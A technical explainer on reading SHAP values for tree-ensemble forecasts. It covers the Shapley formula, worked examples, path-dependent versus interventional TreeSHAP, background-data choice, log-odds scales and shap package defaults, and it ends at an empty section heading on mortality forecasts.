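# Explaining individual machine-learning forecasts with SHAP values: how to read them and where they mislead

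## How SHAP divides one forecast among its inputs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains single outputs of a machine-learning model. It compares the model's output for one case with the model's average output over a set of reference cases, and splits the difference into one signed number per input. *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP* (Molnar, 2023) lists published applications to COVID-19 mortality, wastewater treatment, accident detection and the price of gold.

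A forecast is the number the model outputs for one case, such as next week's demand or a patient's risk of dying. A feature is an input to the model, such as temperature or last month's sales. The background data are the reference cases, and the base value is the model's average output over them. A feature's SHAP value, or contribution, is the signed number that SHAP assigns to it.

SHAP is especially common with models made of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features (is the temperature below 10 degrees? were last month's sales above 400?). Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the forecast. A tree ensemble adds up or averages the outputs of many trees. In a random forest, the trees grow separately on random samples of the data, and the forecast is their average. In gradient boosting, which the software packages XGBoost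 and LightGBM use, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and the forecast is the sum. A small tree's forecast can be explained by reading off the path that the case took through it. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) points out that a list of such paths is no help when there are many trees. On all three medical datasets in the paper, gradient boosting was more accurate than both linear models and neural networks, so giving up ensembles for the sake of readability can make forecasts less accurate.

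SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it "a central solution concept in cooperative game theory", the study of groups that earn something together and must divide it. Under Shapley's rule, members join the group one at a time, and each member's share is the change in earnings when they join, averaged over all possible orders of joining. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, replaced the members with feature values and the earnings with the change in a classifier's prediction. Few people used the method at first, which Molnar suggests was because the papers came without code and the calculation was slow. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the method its present name, showed that six existing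 explanation techniques shared its additive form, and released a Python package, shap. Molnar attributes a good part of the method's later popularity to this package.

### An example worked by hand

*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features. The model's average output is 5. The expected output is 10 when only feature 1 is known and 3 when only feature 2 is known. When both are known, it is 12, which is the forecast to explain. The value function gives the expected output for every set of known features.

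The forecast is 7 above the base value, and SHAP divides that 7 among the features. Suppose we reveal the features' values one at a time and credit each feature with the resulting change in the forecast.

| Order | Start | After one feature | After both | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 5 | 10 | 12 | +5 | +2 |
| 2, then 1 | 5 | 3 | 12 | +9 | −2 |
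| Average | | | | +7 | 0 |

Each feature's contribution differs between the two orders, and nothing in the model makes one order more correct than the other. SHAP averages the two contributions for each feature. Feature 1 gets 7, feature 2 gets 0, and 5 + 7 + 0 = 12.

If the model were a plain sum of separate effects and the features were independent of each other, both rows would show the same credits and averaging would be unnecessary. Lundberg and Lee use averaging to handle all other models, including practically every tree ensemble.

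### The general formula

Write d for the number of features, S for a set of features already known, |S| for the number of features in it, and v(S) for the value function. The SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, including the empty set. The second bracket is the change in expected output when feature i joins the features in S. The first is a weight, and it comes from counting orders. The d features can arrive in d! different orders (d! is d × (d − 1) × … × 1). In |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! of those orders, exactly the features in S come before i. The weight is that share of all orders. With two features both weights are one half, and the formula gives ½(10 − 5) + ½(12 − 3) = 7 for feature 1, as in the table.

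With three features, the weights are no longer equal. Interpretable Machine Learning's lecture slides from LMU Munich, *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation)*, use a random forest that forecasts bike rentals from temperature, humidity and windspeed. The average forecast is 4515, and the forecast for the day being explained is 2573. The calculation for humidity has four lines.

| Already known | Without humidity | With humidity | Change | Weight |
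|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4515 | 4635 | +120 | 2/6 |
| Temperature | 3087 | 3060 | −27 | 1/6 |
| Windspeed | 4359 | 4450 | +91 | 1/6 |
| Temperature and windspeed | 2623 | 2573 | −50 | 2/6 |

The weighted sum for humidity is +34. The same calculation gives −1654 for temperature and −322 for windspeed, and 4515 + 34 − 1654 − 322 = 2573. Learning the humidity raised the expected output in two of the four situations and lowered it in the other two. These changes partly cancel to give +34, but a reader can't tell that from the +34 alone.

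The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature, so twenty features have over a million. This makes the exact calculation impractical for most kinds of model, which is why fast algorithms that use the structure of trees were so important to SHAP's adoption.

Shapley proved that this average is the only rule of division that has four properties together. Efficiency requires the credits to add up exactly to the amount being divided, here the difference between the forecast and the base value. Symmetry gives the same credit to two features that always bring the same change. The dummy property gives zero credit to a feature that never changes anything, like the dog in Molnar's example of friends splitting a taxi fare, which rides along at no extra cost. Additivity means that when two games are combined, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits in the separate games. This last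 property is the practical one for tree ensembles, because software can compute the SHAP values for each tree and then add or average them in the same way as the model combines its trees.

Lundberg and Lee state the requirements somewhat differently. Their local accuracy is the same as efficiency. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same regardless of the other inputs, the feature's SHAP value must not fall. They add a technical condition, missingness, that features absent from the input get zero. The Saabas method, an older shortcut for trees that Lundberg and colleagues examined, violates consistency. It follows only the order in which the questions appear along the tree's path. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if two yes-or-no inputs are both 1, and 0 otherwise, with all four combinations equally common. The average output is 0.25. For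 a case with both inputs at 1, the expected output rises to 0.5 after the first question and to 1 after the second, so the shortcut assigns 0.25 to one input and 0.5 to the other, even though both affect the output in the same way. SHAP gives each 0.375.

The proof shows that only one way of dividing the credit satisfies the four properties once the value function is fixed, but it doesn't explain where numbers like 10 and 3 come from. The four properties also represent one specific version of fairness, a fairly egalitarian one, as Molnar remarks of Shapley values generally.

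### Own effects and shared interactions

The model used feature 2 in the worked example, even though its SHAP value was exactly zero.

Liu and colleagues break the same four numbers down further. Knowing only feature 1 raises the output from 5 to 10, an own effect of +5. Knowing only feature 2 lowers it from 5 to 3, an own effect of −2. Together, these effects would give a forecast of 5 + 5 − 2 = 8, but the actual forecast is 12. The remaining 4 is an interaction, which appears only when both features are known. SHAP splits this equally between the features, so feature 1 gets 5 + 2 = 7 and feature 2 gets −2 + 2 = 0.

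In general, a SHAP value is the feature's own effect, plus half of every interaction it has with one other feature, plus a third of every three-feature interaction that includes it, and so on. Štrumbelj and Kononenko defend the equal shares by arguing that an interaction would not exist without each of its features. That is a reasonable argument for splitting evenly, but the resulting value is still hard to separate into its parts. A zero can mean that the model never uses the feature, or that the feature has two sizeable effects that cancel in this case.

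The documentation for the SHAP Python package includes an extreme example of interaction, a small decision tree that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two yes-or-no inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The average output is 0.5, and it stays 0.5 when only one input is known, so neither input has an effect on its own. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0 and each input gets a SHAP value of −0.25, all of it from interaction. If the second input changes to 0, the output becomes 1 and the first input's SHAP value rises to +0.25, even though the first input is still 1.

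Something similar happens in real data. In *Beyond TreeSHAP*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2024) explained a forecast from a model of California house prices in which latitude made a positive contribution. Most of that contribution came from an interaction with longitude. The model was responding to a specific location, which a single number for latitude describes poorly. Lundberg and colleagues propose showing interactions separately, in a matrix with each feature's own effect on the diagonal and the interactions between pairs elsewhere. This makes explanations longer, since ten features have 45 pairs, and most published explanations give only one number per feature.

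### Waterfall and force plots

The waterfall plot is the usual way to show a single explanation. It starts at the bottom from the base value, labelled E[f(X)], and ends at the top with the forecast, f(x). Each row in between shows one feature's contribution, with a red bar to the right if it is positive and a blue bar to the left if it is negative. The feature's value in this case appears in grey beside its name. According to the SHAP manual, the plot sorts features by the size of their contributions and combines the smallest in one row at the bottom if there are too many for the display limit, which is ten rows by default.

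Molnar prints a SHAP breakdown of one forecast from a model that predicts a person's income class from census data. The base value is 0.779 and the output is 0.999. Marital status contributes +0.05, occupation and education +0.04 each, and four other features +0.02 each. These contributions sum to 0.21, slightly less than the 0.22 difference between the base value and the output, because the printed figures are rounded.

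In such a plot, a small total in the row for the remaining features may be the sum of larger contributions with opposite signs. Only the two ends of the plot are outputs of the model, so the points where one bar stops and the next begins do not show stages that the forecast passed through. In a waterfall of the bike rentals, humidity would come at the bottom and bring the running total from 4515 to 4549. Windspeed would then bring it to 4227, and temperature to 2573. But the model's expected output is 4635 with only humidity known, and 4450 with humidity and windspeed known.

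A force plot shows the same numbers along a single horizontal axis. Red segments for the positive contributions are on the left, blue segments for the negative ones are on the right, and they meet at the forecast. The base value is also marked on the axis. A force plot takes less room than a waterfall plot but makes small contributions harder to compare.

### What a contribution means

A SHAP value of +7 for feature 1 means that, relative to these reference cases, feature 1's value in this case raised the model's output by 7, averaged over the possible orders in which the features could become known. The number may change with different reference cases, and people often read more into it than this.

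Readers may mistake a SHAP value for a slope and expect a feature with a positive contribution to raise the forecast further if it increases. The SHAP documentation gives a counterexample, in which an XGBoost model estimates whether people earned over $50,000 a year in the 1990s. In one person's *waterfall plot*, a capital gain of $2,174 makes a strongly negative contribution. This doesn't mean that a smaller gain would have raised the estimate or that a larger one would lower it. A plot over many people shows that low gains contribute more negatively than no gain at all, which a waterfall plot for one person cannot show. A SHAP value can also have the opposite sign to the slope. Liu and colleagues discuss the function x₁ + 2x₁x₂, with features that average zero. If the features are also uncorrelated, the SHAP value of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −0.75, that is +0.5, yet with x₂ held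 at −0.75, each unit added to x₁ lowers the output by 0.5.

A SHAP value is also not the change that would follow from removing the feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of the two entries is 1. If either entry alone is hidden, the answer is still certain. Judged by removal, both entries are therefore irrelevant, which is absurd, since together they determine the answer. SHAP compares the result with the average of ¾ over all four combinations and gives each entry 1/8. Here the SHAP value seems more sensible, but it measures something different from the effect of removal. In the bike rental example, the two measures even have opposite signs. Humidity has a SHAP value of +34, but treating it as unknown, with temperature and windspeed still known, would raise the forecast from 2573 to 2623. Deleting the humidity column and retraining the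 model would measure a third effect, because the new model could compensate with its other inputs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used retraining in an earlier version of their method but gave it up.

The last misreading is to treat a SHAP value as a feature's causal effect on the real outcome. SHAP values describe how the model arrived at its output, and they still add up when the forecast is badly wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that most attributions become causal only under assumptions that people rarely state and even more rarely satisfy.

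### Log-odds and logged targets

SHAP values are in the units of the model's output, which may not be the units the reader expects. If a model forecasts bike rentals, its SHAP values are in bikes. If an XGBoost classifier forecasts a yes-or-no event, the shap package by default gives SHAP values in log-odds, the scale on which the classifier sums its trees' outputs. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 50%, negative below that and positive above.

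Suppose the base value is −2 and two features contribute +1 each, for a total of 0. As probabilities, −2 is 12%, −1 is 27% and 0 is 50%, so the first step of +1 adds 15 percentage points and the second adds 23, although both have the same length on the plot. The contributions have no order, so neither the 15 nor the 23 can be assigned to a particular feature. Two more steps of +1 would raise the probability to 73% and then 88%, so the steps shrink again above 50%. A contribution of +1 therefore has no fixed size in percentage points, but it always multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by about 2.7, here from 0.14 to 0.37 to 1. A negative contribution does not mean that the probability is below 50%, because that depends only on the total.

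The base value can also be confusing. In the thread *Shap explanation of XGBoost Classifier*, a user of the XGBoost forum converted it to a probability and wondered why the result differed from the share of positive cases in the training data. One reason is that averaging log-odds and then converting the average to a probability gives a different result from averaging the probabilities. For example, two reference cases with log-odds of −4 and 0 have an average of −2, which converts to 12%. Their probabilities are 2% and 50%, which average 26%.

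Some software explains a binary classifier's predicted probability directly instead of its log-odds; PiML's *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations)* describes one such toolkit. The contributions are then in percentage points, which most people find easier, but the change of scale also changes what counts as an interaction. In the earlier example, the base was −2 and two features contributed +1 each. If the base comes from a single reference case and the two effects simply add in log-odds, either feature alone raises the probability from 12% to 27%, and both together raise it to 50%. Two separate effects of 15 points would raise it only to 42%, so there is now an interaction of 8 points that didn't exist in log-odds. SHAP splits it equally, which gives each feature 19 points in total. Neither set of numbers is more correct, but a plot is very hard to read if its scale isn't labelled.

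Forecasters of sales, prices or demand often train a model on the logarithm of the quantity they want, so the SHAP contributions multiply when converted back to the original units. Suppose the base value is 4.61, the natural logarithm of 100, a promotion contributes +0.41 and another feature contributes −0.22. The contributions convert to factors of about 1.5 and 0.8, and the forecast is 100 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 120 units. The promotion multiplied the forecast by 1.5. It would be a mistake to say that it added 50 units, because the number of units depends on the base value and the other factor too. Small contributions can be read as approximate percentage changes, so +0.05 means roughly 5% more and −0.05 roughly 5% less. The converted base value is the geometric mean of the forecasts, which is lower than their ordinary average unless all the forecasts are equal.

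### What it means for a feature to be unknown

All of the arithmetic so far began from expected outputs with some features known and others not. A trained model has no such outputs. It needs a value for every feature, and so something has to stand in for the unknown ones. Three conventions are in wide use:

- Interventional SHAP, also called marginal, fills in the unknown features with values from the background data, without regard to the known ones.
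- Observational SHAP, also called conditional, fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones.
- Path-dependent TreeSHAP sends the case down both branches whenever a tree asks about an unknown feature, and weights the branches by the number of training cases that took each.

The numbers 5, 10, 3 and 12 are interventional SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in 2017 using the conditional expectation, but to make the computation easier they offered the option of assuming that the features are independent, which gives the interventional version. Sarpong and Commey observe that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. Temperature and humidity are not independent, nor are income and education, so the same forecast from the same model can have more than one set of SHAP values.

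## Two trees with the same predictions and different SHAP values

Liu and colleagues built two decision trees that give the same forecast for every possible input. Yet for one input, path-dependent TreeSHAP shows feature 1 raising the forecast in one tree and lowering it in the other. Each tree sorts 2,500 training cases into four leaves by whether feature 1 and feature 2 are each low or high.

| | Feature 2 low | Feature 2 high |
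|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 low | Leaf 1: forecast 10, 500 cases | Leaf 2: forecast −5, 250 cases |
| Feature 1 high | Leaf 3: forecast −5, 250 cases | Leaf 4: forecast 10, 1,500 cases |

Tree A and tree B differ only in that A splits on feature 1 first and B splits on feature 2 first. The two features are correlated, since 2,000 of the 2,500 cases are either low on both or high on both.

The case to explain is low on both features, so its forecast is 10. The base value is (500 × 10 − 250 × 5 − 250 × 5 + 1,500 × 10) / 2,500 = 7, so the two features' SHAP values must sum to 3. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives feature 1 a value of +4.25 in tree A and −1.25 in tree B. Interventional SHAP gives it +1.5 in both trees.

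The table is symmetric, so a tree can fit the training cases equally well with either question first. A training algorithm would have to break the tie arbitrarily, and the sign of feature 1's contribution would depend on that choice.

### Where +4.25 and −1.25 come from

Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the tree's expected output for each set of known features. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes how this is calculated. The procedure starts at the top of the tree. If a split uses a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the case's value. If the feature is unknown, it averages the results from both branches, weighted by the number of training examples that reached each.

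Suppose only feature 1 is known in tree A. The case goes to the low side, as did 750 of the training cases. The next question is about feature 2, which is unknown. Of those 750 cases, 500 went to leaf 1 and 250 to leaf 2, so the expected output is (500 × 10 − 250 × 5) / 750 = 5.

Now suppose only feature 2 is known. The tree splits first on feature 1, so the procedure takes both branches, with weights of 750 and 1,750 out of 2,500. The case has a low value of feature 2, which leads to leaf 1 on one branch and leaf 3 on the other. The expected output is (750 × 10 − 1,750 × 5) / 2,500 = −0.5.

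In tree B the features trade places, and so do the two results.

| Known features | Path-dependent, tree A | Path-dependent, tree B | Interventional, either tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Feature 1 only | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 only | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SHAP value of feature 1 | +4.25 | −1.25 | +1.5 |
| SHAP value of feature 2 | −1.25 | +4.25 | +1.5 |

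Each SHAP value is again an average over the two orders. For feature 1, this gives ½(5 − 7) + ½(10 + 0.5) = 4.25 in tree A and ½(−0.5 − 7) + ½(10 − 5) = −1.25 in tree B.

The problem comes from the weights, which are based on training counts. The counts at any point in a tree cover only the cases that reached it, so they reflect the answers to the questions above it but not to those below. When feature 1 is known in tree A, the weights for feature 2 come from cases that are low on feature 1. Two-thirds of those are low on feature 2, compared with 30% of all cases, so the weights reflect the correlation between the features. When feature 2 is known instead, the weights for feature 1 are 30% and 70%, the shares among all cases. These weights do not reflect the correlation, since two-thirds of the cases that are low on feature 2 are also low on feature 1.

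So the 5 is an observational value and the −0.5 is an interventional one, and path-dependent TreeSHAP mixes them according to which feature the tree splits on first. Using either convention throughout would give feature 1 the same SHAP value in both trees. Interventional SHAP uses −0.5 twice, which gives ½(−0.5 − 7) + ½(10 + 0.5) = 1.5. Observational SHAP uses 5 twice, which gives ½(5 − 7) + ½(10 − 5) = 1.5 as well, but the two results match only because the table happens to be symmetric.

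More training data would not remove the discrepancy. The shares would settle at their true values, still two-thirds in one place and 30% in the other, and feature 1 would still get 4.25 in tree A. The discrepancy disappears if the features are independent, because knowing one feature then gives no information about the other. It also disappears if each tree in the ensemble uses only one feature.

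### Where +1.5 comes from

Interventional TreeSHAP compares the case being explained with each reference case in the background data. For each pair, the known features take their values from the case being explained, and the unknown ones take theirs from the reference case. The Shapley formula then divides the gap between the two forecasts among the features. A feature's final SHAP value is its average share over all reference cases. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) gives a full proof that the algorithm is correct, which the original paper lacked.

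With the 2,500 training cases as background data, there are only four kinds of pair.

| Reference case in | Share of background data | Its forecast | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | 20% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaf 2 | 10% | −5 | 0 | +15 |
| Leaf 3 | 10% | −5 | +15 | 0 |
| Leaf 4 | 60% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 7 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

A reference case in leaf 3 differs from the explained case only in feature 1, so feature 1 gets the whole gap of 15. In leaf 2 only feature 2 differs, so it gets the whole gap, and in leaf 1 neither feature differs, so both get 0. A reference case in leaf 4 differs in both features but has the same forecast. Switching feature 1 to the explained case's value first lowers the output from 10 to −5, and then switching feature 2 raises it back to 10. Feature 1 gets −15 in this order and +15 in the reverse order, which averages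 to 0.

All of feature 1's +1.5 therefore comes from one-tenth of the background data. The order of the questions doesn't affect the calculation because it uses only the forecasts for particular inputs, which are the same in both trees. Filom and colleagues call this property implementation invariance, meaning that two models that give the same outputs for the same inputs should get the same explanations.

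### How trees avoid the sum over all feature sets

Without a shortcut, interventional SHAP needs a forecast for every combination of explained case, reference case and set of features. *SHAP Computation*, a set of teaching notes, multiplies these three counts to get the total number of forecasts. With 100 cases to explain, 100 reference cases and 10 features (1,024 sets), that is about 10 million forecasts, which would take nearly three hours at a millisecond each.

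For trees, most of this work is unnecessary. Additivity allows the software to treat each tree separately, and then each leaf separately, as if the tree were a sum of small models that output the leaf's forecast for inputs that reach it and 0 for all others. Take one leaf, one explained case and one reference case, and look at each step on the path down to the leaf. There are four possibilities:

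- Both cases would take this step, so the feature's value makes no difference here.
- Only the explained case would take it, so the feature must have the explained case's value.
- Only the reference case would take it, so the feature must have the reference case's value.
- Neither case would take it, so no mixture of the two can reach the leaf, and the leaf contributes nothing.

A leaf also contributes nothing if reaching it requires a feature's value from the explained case at one step and the same feature's value from the reference case at another. Otherwise, only one combination of the relevant features reaches the leaf. If that combination takes k features from the explained case and m from the reference case, Laberge and Pequignot show that the Shapley sum reduces to a single term. Each of the k features gets the leaf's forecast times (k − 1)! m! / (k + m)!, and each of the m features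 gets minus the leaf's forecast times k! (m − 1)! / (k + m)!.

For example, when the reference case is in leaf 4, an input reaches leaf 1 only if both features come from the explained case, so each feature gets ½ × 10 = +5. It reaches leaf 2 only if feature 1 comes from the explained case and feature 2 from the reference case, so feature 1 gets ½ × (−5) = −2.5 and feature 2 gets +2.5. Leaf 3 reverses these two credits. An input reaches leaf 4 only if both features come from the reference case, so each gets −5. Feature 1's total is 5 − 2.5 + 2.5 − 5 = 0, as in the table.

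In practice, the software goes through the tree once for each pair and skips every branch that no mixture can reach. If both cases take the same branch at a split, it follows only that one. Otherwise it follows both and records which case the feature's value came from on each. If the same feature appears again lower down, it keeps using the value from that case.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP also goes leaf by leaf, but without reference cases. For a given set of known features, each leaf adds its forecast multiplied by one factor for each feature on its path. The factor for a known feature is 1 if the case's value leads towards the leaf and 0 if it doesn't. For an unknown feature, it is the share of training cases that went that way. The weights in the Shapley formula depend only on how many features are known, so the algorithm can keep one running total for each number of known features instead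 of one for each set. For a path with six different features, that means seven totals instead of 64.

Filom and colleagues compare how much computation it takes to explain one case. For path-dependent TreeSHAP, the computation grows with the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. For interventional TreeSHAP, the number of reference cases replaces the squared depth. With 1,000 trees of depth 6 and 64 leaves each, and ignoring constant factors, the path-dependent method takes about 2.3 million steps per case. The interventional method takes 6.4 million with 100 reference cases and 640 million with 10,000.

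### How much the choice matters in practice

Filom and colleagues give another pair of trees with identical forecasts, this time without the symmetry of the four-leaf example. If feature 2 is negative, the forecast is 2.03 whatever feature 1 is. If feature 2 is positive, the forecast is 1 when feature 1 is negative and 2 when it is positive. One tree splits on feature 2 first and needs only three leaves, while the other splits on feature 1 first and needs four.

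The shares of cases in each region were chosen so that the two possible first questions would reduce the spread of the outcomes almost equally. The remaining variance is about 0.160 with one and 0.158 with the other, so a slightly different training sample could easily produce either tree. For the 27% of cases with a forecast of 1, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives feature 1 about −0.49 and feature 2 about −0.25 in the tree that starts with feature 2. In the other tree, the values are −0.29 and −0.45, so feature 2 now has the contribution that is larger in size. Interventional SHAP gives about −0.40 and −0.35 for both trees.

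Differences like this can have legal consequences in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision. If a lender took those factors from path-dependent SHAP values, an applicant could get different reasons depending on which of two models with the same predictions the lender had trained.

Constructed examples don't show how common such differences are, so Liu and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true distribution of the features. They generated outcomes from the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ plus random noise, trained XGBoost models on them, and compared the estimated SHAP values with each model's true interventional values. When the two features had a correlation of 0.3, the average squared error of path-dependent TreeSHAP did not shrink as the amount of data grew, while the error of FastPD, their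 own algorithm for interventional values, fell substantially.

A repeat of the test used eight features. When every pair had a correlation of 0.7, path-dependent TreeSHAP did noticeably worse, while FastPD stayed accurate. With no correlation, path-dependent TreeSHAP was reliable but still less accurate than FastPD. At each split, path-dependent TreeSHAP uses only the training cases that reached that split, and there may be few of them deep in a tree.

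These simulations measure error against interventional SHAP values, and someone who prefers observational SHAP would choose a different benchmark. But the path-dependent method doesn't reliably estimate observational values either, so its errors are hard to defend as a deliberate choice of convention.

Liu and colleagues also trained XGBoost models on 96 public datasets. They split each model's forecasts into the features' own effects and the interactions between features, and measured the average size of the most important of these. In 33 of the datasets, the path-dependent average differed from the FastPD average by more than 30% for at least one effect or interaction. These averages cover many cases, so the values for a single forecast may differ more.

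One example uses census data on whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. With FastPD, the interaction between age and family role slightly raised the model's output for husbands of prime working age, and was close to zero or slightly negative for wives. The path-dependent calculation gave zero for both. An analyst who saw only the path-dependent result would conclude that the model treats age the same way for husbands and wives in this age range.

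### Compared with whom?

Interventional SHAP gives the same values for both trees, but those values still depend on the background data. Each row of the earlier table of reference cases also shows the values you would get if all the background data came from that row's leaf.

Suppose every reference case lies in leaf 4, where both features are high. The base value is then 10, the same as the forecast, and both features get a SHAP value of 0. But replacing either feature alone with its reference value would lower the forecast from 10 to −5, while replacing both would leave it at 10. A reader who sees only the zeros might wrongly conclude that neither feature matters for this case.

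If every reference case lies in leaf 1, both features also get 0, but this time because the reference cases are low on both features, like the explained case, so the forecast equals the base value. If every reference case lies in leaf 3, the base value is −5 and feature 1 gets the full +15. Feature 1's contribution is therefore 0, 1.5 or 15 depending on the reference cases, even though the model, the case and the forecast stay the same.

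These numbers are all correct. SHAP values explain why a forecast is higher than others, and the background data determine which others it is compared with. Laberge and Pequignot describe interventional SHAP this way, using the example of why a model predicts a higher risk of stroke for one person than for another.

For a forecaster, choosing the background data is therefore part of choosing the question. A retailer explaining the demand forecast for a week in December could compare it with every week of the past three years, and the month would probably get much of the credit. If the retailer used only other December weeks, the month would get exactly 0, because it is the same in all of them, and the credit would go to whatever makes this week unusual, such as a promotion. The first comparison might help someone plan warehouse space over the year, and the second might help someone check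 whether the forecast accounts for the promotion at all.

Liu and colleagues suggest that in fraud detection the relevant comparison group may be the customers the model will score in future, with current customers as a stand-in. Path-dependent TreeSHAP normally doesn't let the user choose the comparison group, because its weights come from the training cases. Its SHAP values are therefore relative to the training data, even if those data are old or deliberately unbalanced.

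### What the software does by default

According to SHAP's documentation, the shap package's explainer for trees uses the interventional method if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent method otherwise. This has been the default since version 0.47 (March 2025). Before that, Lundberg and colleagues described the path-dependent method as the default in 2019, and by 2023 Filom and colleagues gave the interventional one. A SHAP plot in an older publication could therefore come from either method, unless the text specifies which.

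XGBoost and LightGBM can also compute SHAP values themselves. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that both use the path-dependent method. An analyst who gets SHAP values directly from XGBoost and then runs shap with background data may therefore see different values for the same forecast, even if the code is correct.

The choice of scale can also determine the method. According to the documentation, shap can explain a tree model's output as a probability only with the interventional method, so explanations in percentage points require background data.

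The documentation for the tree explainer recommends between 100 and 1,000 randomly chosen reference cases as background data. But the object that holds the data has a setting called max_samples, which defaults to 100. If the user supplies more cases than that, the package uses only a random sample of 100. For years it did this silently. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, records an information-level message when this happens. Python normally hides such messages, so many users will still not see it. The notes for the release candidate of version 0.53.0 list no change to the limit or to the default method.

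The two trees illustrate how much the limit can reduce precision. Feature 1's SHAP value is 15 times the share of reference cases in leaf 3. That share is 10% across all 2,500 cases, which gives a value of 1.5. In random samples of 100, the share has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so the SHAP value has a standard deviation of 0.45. In about a quarter of such samples, the value would fall below 1.05 or above 1.95. With 1,000 reference cases, its standard deviation would drop to about 0.14.

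A hundred reference cases are often enough for broad patterns. In the test on 96 datasets, FastPD's results with 100 reference cases differed by more than 30% from its results with the full background data in 9 datasets. With 50 reference cases, they differed by that much in 18. Liu and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with twice as many reference cases, say 200 after 100, to see whether the results change. In shap, this requires raising max_samples first, or the second run will also use 100.

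### Speed and the newer algorithms

The path-dependent method became popular because it was fast. When Lundberg and colleagues introduced TreeSHAP, the alternatives were general-purpose methods that estimate Shapley values by running a model many times on sampled inputs. Lundberg and colleagues calculated that precise estimates from these methods for their kidney disease dataset would take almost two days of processor time for ordinary SHAP values and more than three years for interactions. TreeSHAP was several orders of magnitude faster for models of moderate size, which made it practical to explain every case in a dataset and look for patterns.

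The path-dependent method also needs only the model, since the trees store the training counts, which helps when the training data are confidential or no longer available. Because it doesn't draw a sample of reference cases, its results don't vary with the sample. In the two-tree example, however, it gives either 4.25 or −1.25 depending on which tree is used, even though both trees make the same predictions.

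Speed is a weaker argument now than it was then. Liu and colleagues timed several methods on an XGBoost model with 20 trees of depth 5, using the same cases as background data and as cases to explain. One was an algorithm for interventional SHAP that Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci published in 2023.

| Method | 1,000 cases | 8,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP by brute force | 217 s | 13,722 s |
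| Interventional TreeSHAP in shap, without the limit of 100 | 4.86 s | 295 s |
| Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci | under 0.2 s | 1.26 s |
| FastPD | under 0.2 s | 1.26 s |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 0.016 s | 0.09 s |

The programs are written in different languages and use different code, so small differences in the table mean little. The growth from one column to the next is more informative. With eight times as many cases, interventional TreeSHAP takes about 60 times as long, because it compares every explained case with every reference case. The two newer algorithms take roughly seven or eight times as long. The path-dependent method is still more than ten times as fast as the next fastest, but for a model of this size the difference is about a second.

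FastPD saves time by processing the background data only once. It sends every background case through each tree and, for each set of features on the path to a leaf, stores the share of cases that would reach that leaf if the splits on those features were ignored. To compute the expected output for a new case when only some features are known, it follows the case's values at splits on those features and takes both branches at the others. It then averages the forecasts of the leaves it reaches, weighting each by the share stored for the known features.

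In tree A, for example, 500 cases reach leaf 1, but 750 would reach it without the question about feature 1. For leaf 2, the counts are 250 and 1,750. With only feature 1 known, FastPD uses the larger counts and gets (750 × 10 − 1,750 × 5) / 2,500 = −0.5. Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the smaller counts, 500 and 250, and gets 5.

FastPD computes the expected output for every set of features, so it also gives each feature's own effect and the interactions that a single SHAP value combines. It handles deep trees poorly because the number of counts it stores can double with each new feature on a path. This mainly affects random forests with deep trees, since gradient boosting usually uses shallow ones (XGBoost's default maximum depth is 6).

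Filom and colleagues found a way to calculate interventional values without background data for CatBoost, another gradient boosting package. CatBoost's trees use the same split at every point on a given level, so the leaves form a complete grid, and their training counts are enough to calculate all the shares that interventional SHAP requires. Liu and colleagues' two trees also have this form. Adding the counts in leaves 1 and 3 shows that 750 cases are low on feature 2, the number missing from the path-dependent calculation. Filom and colleagues' algorithm calculates the SHAP values for every leaf of every tree in advance and stores them in a table, so explaining a new case only requires looking up its leaves and adding the entries. The values are relative to the entire training set rather than a sample of 100.

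Ordinary XGBoost and LightGBM trees don't usually form a complete grid, so their leaf counts aren't enough for interventional SHAP, which still needs background data. The Python package shapiq offers both path-dependent and interventional SHAP for trees and uses the path-dependent method by default. According to its documentation, the interventional version also calculates exact interactions among any number of features.

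## Mortality forecasts and correlated inputs

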